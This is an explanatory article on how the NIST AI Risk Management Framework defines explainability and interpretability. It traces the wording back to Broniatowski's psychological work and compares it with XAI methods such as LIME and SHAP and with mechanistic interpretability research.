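# "Explainable and Interpretable" in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

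## What does the NIST framework say about explainability and interpretability?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards, released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. According to NIST's page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the aim is to better manage the risks that AI brings to individuals, organisations and society.

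Section 3 of the framework, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; enhanced privacy; and fairness, with harmful bias managed. In the section's diagram, validity and reliability form the base for the others. Accountability and transparency are in a tall box at the side because NIST considers them relevant to all the others. Explainability and interpretability share one of the five remaining boxes, and NIST covers them in the four short paragraphs of section 3.5.

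### The two definitions

NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". It defines interpretability as the meaning of AI systems' output "in the context of their designed functional purposes", that is, what the systems were built to do.

Suppose a bank builds a model that scores loan applications to predict missed payments. Explainability covers how the model turns income, debts and payment history into a score. Interpretability covers what a score of 580 means, given the model's purpose. A person can understand one without the other. A data scientist new to the bank may follow the arithmetic without knowing at what score the bank refuses a loan, while a loan officer may know what to do with a 580 without knowing how the model calculated it.

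A simplified diagram, a list of the most influential inputs and a full technical description could all qualify as a "representation", because Section 3.5 contains no test of whether the representation matches what the system computed.

The definition of interpretability has a different gap, because it refers to the designers' purpose and people often use systems for other purposes. At the end of the section, NIST widens the idea to include what a decision means to the user, which may be far from what the designers intended. For example, an applicant whom a bank has turned down wants to know whether other lenders will do the same, but the bank did not build its model to answer that.

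### The assumption about risk, and the remedies

NIST expects both properties to help the people who operate, oversee or use a system understand what it does and how far to trust it. Its "underlying assumption" is that people perceive negative risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context.

This is an assumption about perceived risk, and it fits some cases better than others. It fits a loan officer who distrusts a score because it comes as a bare number, but not one who fully understands the score and distrusts it because the model has misjudged self-employed applicants all year. A better description would not reduce the risk in the second case, and could increase it if it reassured the officer. NIST gives no evidence for the assumption in section 3.5, but refers readers to two of its own reports, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and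 a 2021 study of the theory behind the two definitions, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

NIST also writes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor, and that they lend themselves to documentation, audit and governance. These benefits have little to do with how people perceive the system. For example, an engineer who can see which input produced a bad score has a chance of fixing the fault.

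NIST suggests a different remedy for each property. If a system lacks explainability, the organisation can describe how it functions, and should tailor the description to the reader's role, knowledge and skill. If interpretability is at risk, the organisation can often address this by explaining why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation. Both remedies are forms of communication, the first about the system in general and the second about a single output, so an organisation could apply either without altering the model. If nobody could describe the model, though, the organisation would presumably have to change it. NIST does not promise that either remedy will work, saying only that the first "may" manage the risk and the second "often can" address it.

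### "What happened", "how" and "why"

NIST ends the section by distinguishing three characteristics by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

The "check engine" light on a car's dashboard is a simple example. The light came on at 8:40 in the morning and the car's computer stored a fault code, which is what happened. A sensor in the exhaust had sent readings outside the range the computer accepts, and the computer switched on the lamp, which is how it happened. Most drivers can't use this information. They need to know that the light warns of a fault in the engine or its emission controls, and that they should take the car to a garage. A mechanic already knows what the light is for, and needs the code and the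 sensor readings. NIST advises tailoring descriptions to the audience because people need different information about the same event.

The example also shows that "why" is ambiguous. If a driver asks why the light came on, "because the oxygen sensor gave a bad reading" is a good answer in ordinary English, but under NIST's scheme it answers "how" because it describes a mechanism. The two questions are distinct only if "why" means something like "for what purpose, and with what significance" rather than "from what cause".

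In section 3.4, NIST defines transparency as how much information people can get about an AI system they interact with and about what it produces, even if they do not realise they are dealing with AI. This information includes the training data, design decisions, the model's structure, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. Much of this dates from long before the system produced any output, so transparency covers more than the question "what happened?" suggests. NIST adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that outsiders will struggle to tell whether an opaque system has these qualities.

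### Trade-offs

At the start of section 3, NIST warns that an organisation may have to give up some of one characteristic to get more of another. Two of its examples involve interpretability.

NIST notes that interpretability can conflict with privacy, but it does not give an example. A bank, for instance, might explain a loan refusal by showing the applicant three earlier borrowers with similar finances who stopped paying. This would help the applicant understand the refusal, but it would also disclose the borrowers' financial information.

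The other tradeoff is between interpretability and predictive accuracy. The typical choice is between an eight-factor scorecard that staff can read in a minute and a model that combines thousands of factors and predicts missed payments somewhat better. The word "interpretability" is odd here under NIST's own definitions, because the larger model's score can still have a perfectly clear meaning for the loan officer. The bank loses the ability to follow the model's mechanism, which NIST calls explainability. NIST seems to have slipped here into the usage of many machine-learning researchers, who call a model interpretable when a person can follow its workings.

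NIST presents both conflicts as possibilities that "may emerge" in certain scenarios and that organisations "might face". It does not rank the characteristics or set a minimum for any of them, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake in the setting. NIST asks organisations to resolve it openly and to be able to justify the result. It also considers systems undesirable if they are accurate but opaque and uninterpretable, secure but unfair, or transparent but inaccurate.

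### How NIST arrived at the text

Congress asked NIST to define both explainability and interpretability. Wiley Connect's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm's summary, traces the task to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In the provision, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress told NIST's director to work with other public and private bodies on a voluntary framework within two years of January 1, 2021, and to update it periodically. The framework was to "establish common definitions and characterizations" for aspects of trustworthiness. Congress listed twelve, with explainability first and interpretability last, and defined neither. It also ruled out requiring specific technology products, and section 3.5 accordingly names no explanation tool or method.

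NIST's definitions of explainability and interpretability may not be "common" ones. NIST quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for validity, reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety, but for explainability and interpretability it quotes no outside standard and refers only to two of its own reports.

The wording goes back to NIST's draft paper *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (October 15, 2021). NIST had already proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI in a request for public comment, and in the paper it sorted a longer list into three groups. Technical attributes, such as accuracy, were those an automated process could measure. Socio-technical attributes needed human judgement. Guiding principles, such as fairness, depended on a society's values. Explainability and interpretability were listed separately among the socio-technical attributes, and transparency was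 a guiding principle.

NIST then published a concept paper in December 2021, a first full draft in March 2022 and a second in August 2022, judging by the copies linked in Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework*. By January 2023, NIST had merged the two entries into one.

| | NIST, October 2021 | NIST, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Separate entries | One joint entry |
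| Explainability | The user's perception of how the model works | A representation of the system's underlying mechanisms |
| Interpretability | How far users can tell whether the model keeps to its function, and what the output implies for their other decisions | The meaning of the output in light of the system's designed purpose |
| Assumed source of perceived risk | For explainability, a lack of technical background; for interpretability, an inability to make sense of the output | An inability to make sense of the output, for both |
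| Remedy for poor interpretability | Communicate the interpretation that the designers intended | Describe why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation |

The merger made NIST's account less clear. In 2021, NIST attributed perceived risk to a different cause for each of the three terms: people lacked information (transparency), lacked the technical knowledge to use it (explainability), or could not tell what the output meant for them (interpretability). Each cause suggested its own remedy. The 2023 text keeps only the cause given for interpretability and applies it to explainability as well. NIST still advises organisations to fit their descriptions to the reader's knowledge and skill, but it no longer gives the reason, which is that users may lack technical background.

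The change in the definition of explainability also matters. In the 2021 version, the risk was that a person would misunderstand how the model worked and then be surprised by what it did. One can test for this by asking people what output they expect from a given input. The framework now defines explainability as a "representation of the mechanisms", which can exist in a file even if no one has understood it.

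The draft also has the fullest account of how the three properties depend on one another. The final text covers this in half a sentence, calling them distinct characteristics that support each other. In the draft, transparency comes first because a user needs "dots to connect". It does not guarantee explainability, because a user without training in machine learning may learn nothing from a model even when every detail is open to inspection. It does not guarantee interpretability either, because too much detail can overload the reader. Interpretations tend to be simple and categorical, such as "safe" or "not safe". NIST called interpretability the "glue" between the information that comes with an output and judgements about values such as privacy and safety.

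The 2023 framework omits two further remarks from the draft. In the draft, NIST acknowledged that communicating the designers' intended interpretation "remains an open area of research". It also noted that researchers can readily use psychometric instruments to measure how many people hold each interpretation of an output. Such measurement would be a more practical starting point than anything in section 3.5 for an organisation that wanted to check its interpretability in NIST's sense.

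### Where the framework stands

Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. The NIST page for the framework carried a notice of the revision in June 2026, as did the agency's online copy of section 3 in July. NIST does not appear to have released a draft by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether section 3.5 will remain as it is. The agency has continued to build on the 2023 text, publishing a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

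According to RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an unofficial guide for risk managers, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the framework. The guide says the revision will remove certain language but keep the four core functions, under which NIST groups its recommended tasks. This second-hand summary is too general to show what will happen to the two definitions.

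Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but leaves earlier documents unchanged, according to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

Unless Congress amends the statute, any revision of the framework must still include common definitions of both explainability and interpretability. NIST can reword the definitions and separate them again.

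## Where does the split between "how" and "why" come from, and does it hold up?

NIST published the reasoning behind its two definitions in April 2021, almost two years before the framework. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) noted that computer scientists often use the two words interchangeably, and argued from experimental psychology that they refer to different things. In Broniatowski's account, an explanation is justified by the system's implementation, and an interpretation is justified by the system's functional purpose.

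### Gist and verbatim

The argument rests on fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain memory and decision-making. Suppose a weather model gives a 6.1342% chance of rain. According to the theory, a person who reads this stores both the exact figure (the verbatim representation) and a bottom-line meaning such as "essentially no chance of rain" (the gist). People form the two in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the stored figure. When they decide whether to go to the beach, they prefer the least precise representation that still separates the options. They first try "some" against "none", then "more" against "less" if that doesn't settle the matter, and turn to the exact numbers only if both comparisons fail.

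Experts rely on gist more than novices do. Broniatowski illustrates this with hypothetical programs that detect malicious accounts on a social network. One is right 52.4% of the time, which a computer scientist reads as "no better than a coin toss". Another is right 26.7% of the time. A novice would rank it last, but an expert sees that reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

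The example also shows a danger in gist that Broniatowski does not discuss. A reader who stops at the gist will not notice that the same table contains a mistake. In it, 83.4% of the accounts that the "coin toss" program flags are malicious, and the program catches 63.7% of all malicious accounts. No program with those two figures can be right only 52.4% of the time. If half the accounts were malicious, it would be right about 76% of the time.

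Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, accepts that certain biases grow with experience because people come to rely more on gist. Because Reyna also links these biases to healthier outcomes, the paper does not treat them simply as errors.

Fuzzy-trace theory separates exact representations from simple ones, whereas NIST's definitions separate mechanism from purpose. Broniatowski connects the two distinctions by observing that explanations are typically detailed and technical, which makes them closer to verbatim representations than interpretations are. That is often true, but one can also give the gist of a mechanism or specify a purpose precisely.

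### The rental application

Broniatowski's main example is a landlord's model that recommends rejecting an applicant who has no rental history. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Broniatowski gives no coefficients, so the ones here are invented:

score = −2.2 + 0.8 × (monthly income ÷ monthly rent) + 0.5 × (years of rental history) − 0.4 × (bills missed in the past year)

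probability of paying the rent on time = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The landlord accepts anyone with a probability of at least 0.60. The applicant earns $3,000 a month, wants a $1,000 apartment, has never rented before and missed one bill last year. The score is −2.2 + 2.4 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.2, which converts to a probability of 0.45. This is below 0.60, so the landlord turns the applicant down.

The explanation consists of that calculation, the weights and the threshold. It would be the same whatever the landlord wanted the number for. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a financial risk because nothing shows that they pay rent reliably. Broniatowski points out that the applicant can understand this without knowing machine learning, and can act on it by building a rental history. With these coefficients, two years of renting would raise the probability to 0.69.

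Getting from the calculation to the interpretation requires a comparison. The missing rental history contributes zero to the applicant's score, so it becomes the reason for the refusal only when the applicant is compared with somebody else, such as a tenant with the same income and rent, four years of rental history and no missed bills. That tenant scores 2.2, and rental history accounts for 2.0 of the 2.4 points between them.

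Comparing the application with one for a $750 apartment gives different advice, because the probability would rise to 0.65 and the landlord would accept. "This apartment is too expensive for your income" is therefore just as true as "you have no rental history", and it is more useful to someone who cannot build a rental history until a landlord accepts them. The coefficients do not determine which reason to give, which supports Broniatowski's view that an interpretation needs knowledge of the person and the setting.

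The example also makes it possible to separate the two distinctions that Broniatowski brings together:

| | About the mechanism | About the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The score was −0.2 and the probability 0.45 | The landlord wants tenants with at least a 0.60 probability of paying on time |
| Bottom line | The lack of rental history hurt the score most | The landlord sees you as a risk |

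NIST's "explainability" seems to match the top left cell, and its "interpretability" the bottom right. A letter to the applicant could reasonably use the explanation in the bottom left, which is simple but still describes the mechanism.

### What "why" asks for

A rental applicant who asks "why did you turn me down?" may want to know the decision's cause, its justification or its significance. The cause is that the score fell below the threshold. A justification would have to show that it is reasonable to treat people without a rental history as risks. The significance is what the refusal means for the applicant's search, such as whether other landlords are likely to refuse too.

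Interpretability in NIST's sense only partly covers justification. Broniatowski writes that a program for sorting job applicants by merit is a poor one if it sorts them by age or race, because it fails its functional purpose. This tests whether the program serves its purpose, but not whether the purpose is justified. A landlord's model could serve its purpose perfectly, and the applicant could still have good grounds to object to that purpose.

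Broniatowski does not reserve "why" for interpretations either. In the job example, "the explanation for why a particular classification decision was made" refers to the program's implementation. In the rental example, the interpretation centers on the lack of a rental history, but Broniatowski also gives a human landlord's statement, "because you don't have a rental history", as an example of a causal explanation.

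Broniatowski would reply that the same words can be both an explanation and an interpretation, because each is justified differently. "You have no rental history" is a correct explanation if rental history affected the score in the way the speaker claims, and a good interpretation if it connects the refusal to something the landlord cares about and helps the applicant decide what to do. Broniatowski also concedes that the dichotomy is "not absolute". For a developer who understands the model and the rental market, the explanation and the interpretation may be nearly the same, because the developer can read the meaning straight from the coefficients.

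The words "how" and "why" themselves come from two other bodies of work that Broniatowski draws on. In construal level theory, another psychological theory, "why" questions call for more abstract thinking than "how" questions. The engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technical experts cope with complex systems such as nuclear power plants, arranged descriptions of a system in levels from its physical parts up to its purpose. Broniatowski applies Rasmussen's scheme to a system that recommends loans:

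| Level | In the loan system |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Recommending loans |
| Abstract function | Determining a credit score |
| General function | A deep neural network |
| Physical function | Computation |
| Physical form | Workstations and data storage |

Each level answers "how?" for the level above it and "why?" for the level below. The system determines a credit score to recommend loans, so the loan recommendation is the "why" of the credit score. The credit score is in turn the "why" of the neural network. Whether something is a "how" or a "why" therefore depends on the level you start from. "You have no rental history" is hard to classify because it belongs in the middle, naming both an input to the model and something landlords care about.

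The framework leaves out these levels and pairs "how" and "why" with one characteristic each. This works well enough for accounts at opposite ends of the scale, such as a list of coefficients and advice to a tenant. It helps less with the short statements of reasons that people usually receive, because most of them fall in between.

### Clear but inaccurate accounts

Whichever question an account answers, the person who receives it may understand it perfectly and still come away with a false belief. NIST covered this problem in the second report that section 3.5 cites. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

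- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

As Phillips and colleagues point out, a system can satisfy the first two principles with a wrong explanation. Suppose the landlord's letter gives the applicant's new job as the reason for the rejection. The applicant understands this and may wait a year before applying again. But the model has no input for time in a job, so waiting will not help unless something else changes.

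A letter that cited the missed bill as the reason would be harder to judge. The missed bill did lower the score, but without it the probability would have been 0.55, which is still too low. The letter would therefore mislead the applicant about what needs to change, even though it would be right that the missed bill hurt the application. Phillips and colleagues accept some loss of detail, since a short explanation suited to a lay reader cannot fully describe the system. They do not specify how much an organization may omit, and they describe measures of explanation accuracy as still in development.

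They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The landlord could describe the calculation correctly and still have turned away someone who would have paid every month. People can easily confuse the two because a fluent explanation makes a decision sound right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions in plain language. The explanations could convince users of a wrong diagnosis, though the effect was much weaker in people with clinical training.

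Knowledge limits matter in the rental case too. If the landlord had built the model only from records of people who had rented before, its score for a first-time renter would be an extrapolation, so the right output might be no recommendation.

Broniatowski wrote "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" with six others, but the paper uses "explanation" for both explanation and interpretation. Its third principle supplies the test of accuracy that section 3.5 lacks.

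### Two experiments

Two studies have tested whether users distinguish the two properties. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) recruited 86 people to try prototype tools that build machine-learning models automatically. Of these, 43 completed at least one test and rated the tool on a long questionnaire, which the researchers condensed into 39 items. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together.

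The items fell into four groups, which the researchers named discovery, interpretability, explainability and visualization. Items about whether the results made sense were in the interpretability group, and items about how the system made its predictions were in the explainability group. This counts in the theory's favor because the researchers had not built the split into the questionnaire, which they originally wrote to measure usefulness, meaningfulness and relevance.

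The evidence is thin, though. The study had roughly one user per item, and a factor analysis of such a small sample can produce groups of items that would not appear in another sample. Explainability accounted for only 5% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 12% for interpretability and 38% for discovery. One item, about explaining the reasoning behind a prediction, was strongly associated with two groups. Interpretability and explainability were also "somewhat correlated". The researchers had hypothesized that people encode the two in memory separately and in parallel, but a questionnaire can show only that people rate them differently.

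The second study, *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024), tested whether gist helps people make decisions. The data came from 205 online workers who used Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how web links spread on social media. Each worker judged whether one of three links was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. The tool showed, for example, how many platforms the link had spread to and what share of the tweets came from the most active 10% of accounts.

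All the workers received a tutorial on how the tool calculates these figures. A randomly chosen group also received a section called "The Bottom Line" on what the figures mean. This group read, for instance, that a link that has spread to several platforms might be part of a campaign, and that most links score 1 or lower on this measure.

The extra section helped workers tell the links apart. On a seven-point scale, workers who had it rated the clearly coordinated link an average of 2.0 points higher than the uncoordinated link, compared with 1.0 point for workers who did not. The interaction between tutorial and link was statistically significant but small (F(2,199) = 3.74, p = 0.03, partial eta squared 0.04), accounting for about 4% of the variation that the other effects left unexplained. The tutorial did not significantly change the rating of any single link, and neither group reliably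 distinguished the clearly coordinated link from one that was only possibly coordinated.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the gist itself. Workers who saw only the basic tutorial got no guidance on using the figures to judge a link, so any instructions, gist or not, might have given the others the same advantage. The others also had more to read, and Gleaves and Broniatowski could not measure how long they spent reading it. The researchers reasonably argue that fatigue cannot explain the result, because the more successful group had read both parts. But the longer tutorial may still have helped by keeping people's attention on the figures for longer. The study supports telling users what a system's numbers indicate, but it does not show that this advice has to be a gist.

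### Do the ratings support the split?

Gleaves and Broniatowski also asked the workers to rate the tool's interpretability and explainability. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation, which is high for two properties that are supposed to be distinct. The correlation between interpretability and discovery was about the same, at 0.73.

The main evidence for a difference is that numeracy predicted ratings of interpretability but not of explainability. In the researchers' model, a worker who answered every question on a mathematics test correctly would rate interpretability 1.03 points higher than one who answered none correctly (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 2.04). The estimate for explainability was 0.55 points (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.61). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that numeracy may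 well have the same effect on both ratings. The results for confidence in one's own mathematical ability have the same pattern and weakness.

Another result does not fit the theory well. If gist makes a system interpretable, the gist tutorial should have raised the interpretability ratings, but the increase of 0.37 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The workers improved at the task, but it is not clear that the tool made more sense to them.

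Gleaves and Broniatowski found that workers who gave the tool higher interpretability ratings were better at telling the links apart. They decided on this analysis after seeing that numeracy was related to those ratings, so the result needs confirmation in a new sample. They got similar results with the discovery ratings, which suggests that the effect is not specific to interpretability. Running the same analysis on the explainability ratings would test the split more directly, but they do not report doing so.

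Neither study is independent of the theory it tests. Broniatowski is an author of both, and the 2024 questionnaire uses items selected from the 2020 one. In the second study's sample, oddly, workers who reported more experience with data science tended to do worse on the mathematics test. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason, and recommend repeating the work with professional computer scientists or with subject experts such as journalists who cover misinformation.

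### The physician study

Ratings also cannot show whether a person has misunderstood the system, as Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues acknowledge in their slides, *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*. A user who confidently misreads an output may rate it as highly interpretable. The slides outline a study of doctors and medical students that would also record their decisions.

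Participants would read about eight hypothetical emergency-room patients with respiratory infections and decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. Some would get help from one of two simple statistical models. The team would explain the model in exact detail, through its gist for a computer scientist, or through its gist for a clinician. The six combinations of model and explanation, plus a control group without a model, make seven conditions. The patients would differ in whether the medical guidelines, the clinical gist and the model favored antibiotics, which would help show which of these the participants followed.

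*Gist Representations and Decision-Making Processes Affecting Antibiotic Prescribing for Children* (Marti, Hamdy and Broniatowski, 2022) found that clinicians' gist representations played a mediating role in their decisions about ear infections. The study did not involve AI, so it is not evidence about whether explanations and interpretations of a model differ.

The new design has its own problem. The team plans to treat agreement with the model as a sign that the model is interpretable and explainable, but it also expects people with a poorer grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when the model is wrong. Agreement could therefore indicate either good or poor understanding. The team would need to look separately at the cases where the model gives bad advice.

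The slides are undated but cite the 2023 framework. They list only expected results, with the final survey and a pilot still to come. The team does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

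## How do AI researchers use the same two words?

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods to make machine-learning outputs understandable to people. They used both words before NIST defined them, and many treat them as synonyms. A literature review that Broniatowski cites calls the concepts "closely related" and finds that machine-learning researchers use "interpretable" more often than "explainable".

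*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something to people, or to put it in terms they can understand. Under this definition, a system can't be interpretable without being explainable, or the reverse, as it can in NIST's framework. The definition also leaves open whether the explanation concerns the model's mechanism or the meaning of its output. The paper proposes several tests, one of which gives people an explanation and an input and asks them to predict the model's output. In NIST's terms, passing this test shows that they understand the explanation, but not that they understand the interpretation.

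Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, does distinguish the two words, but differently. Rudin calls a model "interpretable" if its form is restricted, for example to a short list of rules, so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin calls it "explainable" when a second model provides a post-hoc explanation of its outputs.

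People can follow the arithmetic in the landlord's formula from the rental example, which makes it interpretable in Rudin's terms and explainable in NIST's. A model that is explainable in Rudin's sense may meet neither of NIST's definitions, because the second model used to explain it need not work the same way. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. Most such programs use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule based on race. A judge would then read that the program had rated someone a risk for being black, even though it did not use race. Rudin prefers to call such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

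Rudin also disputes that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use, predicts re-arrest from more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, three rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. In NIST's terms, this dispute is about explainability.

Researchers find the vocabulary hard to follow. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and co-authors complained that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about "interpretability", and vice versa.

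### What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME and SHAP are two widely used post-hoc methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to a model's internals. They applied it to a program that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". For a single post, the method works like this:

1. LIME makes many altered copies of the post, each with a random selection of words removed.
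2. It runs the program on every copy and records the predicted probability of "atheism".
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. It picks a small number of words and fits a linear formula that predicts the program's answers from which of those words are present.
5. It shows the user the words and their weights.

The program classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The developers learned from this that they could not trust the program or the test that had produced the 94%.

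LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts of the input it hides, which are words for text and patches for images. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how each one changes the expected prediction. Because the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For input i out of M inputs, the contribution is

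φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive division has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, missing inputs get zero, and an input's contribution never falls when a change to the model leaves that input's effect the same or larger.

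For a linear model with independent inputs, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. The table shows this calculation for the rental applicant who scored −0.2, using invented averages for the landlord's other applicants.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income ÷ rent | 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 |
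| Years of rental history | 0 | 4 | 0.5 × (−4) = −2.0 |
| Missed bills | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 |

The average score is −2.2 + 2.8 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 2.4. The contributions add up to −2.6, which brings the score down to −0.2. Rental history makes by far the largest contribution.

Now suppose the building is next to a university and the average applicant has rented for only half a year. The contribution of rental history shrinks to 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, and income becomes the main reason for the low score, although the formula and the applicant have not changed. In SHAP, the choice of data for the average therefore settles the question "compared with whom?" by default.

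The order matters when the landlord wants to explain the probability instead of the score. Each unrevealed input is given its value from the first set of averages. Revealing the missing rental history first lowers the probability by 0.32, from 0.92 to 0.60, while revealing it last lowers the probability by 0.41, from 0.86 to 0.45. The average drop over all six orders is 0.36.

SHAP can also attribute part of a score to an input that the model ignores. Suppose the landlord's formula included age with a weight of zero. Learning that an applicant is 20 would still lower the expected rental history, and therefore the expected score, so SHAP would attribute part of a low score to age. A common shortcut, treating the inputs as independent, avoids this problem but averages over people who could not exist, such as 20-year-olds with thirty years of rental history.

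### Which NIST heading do they fall under?

Broniatowski argues that the outputs of LIME and SHAP are neither explanations nor interpretations, at least until a person has done more work. They give users "a stimulus that they must then explain or interpret". An applicant cannot tell what to do next from a contribution of −2.0 for rental history. The number also does not describe the inside of the model, because LIME, in Broniatowski's words, describes "a different model whose results are only correlated with the original model".

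That last criticism is a little too strong. LIME changes the input and observes what the program does, which is an experiment and more than a correlation. But the experiment doesn't examine how the program works internally.

If an organisation has to choose, explainability is the better heading. The output concerns what drove a result, and its main users are developers looking for faults, a use NIST lists among the benefits of explainable systems. In the landlord's case it is a "representation of the mechanisms", because the contributions come directly from the weights, but for a neural network it is at best a summary of how the model's output responds to the inputs.

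### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a neural network, which it learned in training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) places the work within explainable AI, so in this usage interpretability is a branch of explainability.

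Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), write that the field aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. They consider a network's decision-making understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or to do something practical, such as control it better.

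Sharkey and colleagues also use "how" and "why", but differently from NIST. They associate LIME, SHAP and similar methods with a question about a single decision, "Why did my model make this particular decision?", and mechanistic interpretability with a question about a general ability, "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Both questions are about causes, so NIST would class both under explainability.

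Researchers at the company Anthropic study its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku by locating "features", interpretable concepts inside the model, and linking them into "circuits". *ADAG* (2026) defines a circuit as the part of a model's computation that remains after researchers discard whatever was irrelevant to the output. The Anthropic researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that their graph showed the model first determining internally that Dallas is in Texas, and then arriving at "Austin" from the features "Texas" and "say a capital".

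A graph like this is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the model's internal values. In another case from the same work, researchers gave the model the prompt "the opposite of small is". When they replaced the values for "antonym" with values for "synonym", the model answered "little" instead of "large". Researchers cannot run this kind of test with LIME, because it changes only the input.

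In NIST's terms, the Dallas circuit belongs under explainability. It shows how the model got to "Austin", and it would be the same for a schoolchild and a travel agent. It doesn't show whether either of them should rely on the answer. Broniatowski describes an explanation as "independent of context", and some researchers state their ambition in very close terms. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, write about the hope of reading a network like a computer program and getting a "context-independent" description of its computation.

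The mapping is imperfect because the labels in a circuit are themselves judgements about meaning. People decide to call one pattern of numbers in the model "Texas". Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions, and they note that describing the parts "can be called 'interpretation'". This step used to depend on slow manual work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features instead, and on questions like the Dallas one it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

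A wrong label can make an explanation misleading even when the numbers are right. If the "Texas" feature also responded to Oklahoma, the graph would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's next answer. Labeling a feature is interpretation in the everyday sense, but NIST's definition does not cover it, because that definition concerns what the output means to a user, not what a part inside the model means. Rasmussen's levels fit better, since "Texas" is the "why" of the numbers below it and part of the "how" of the answer above it.

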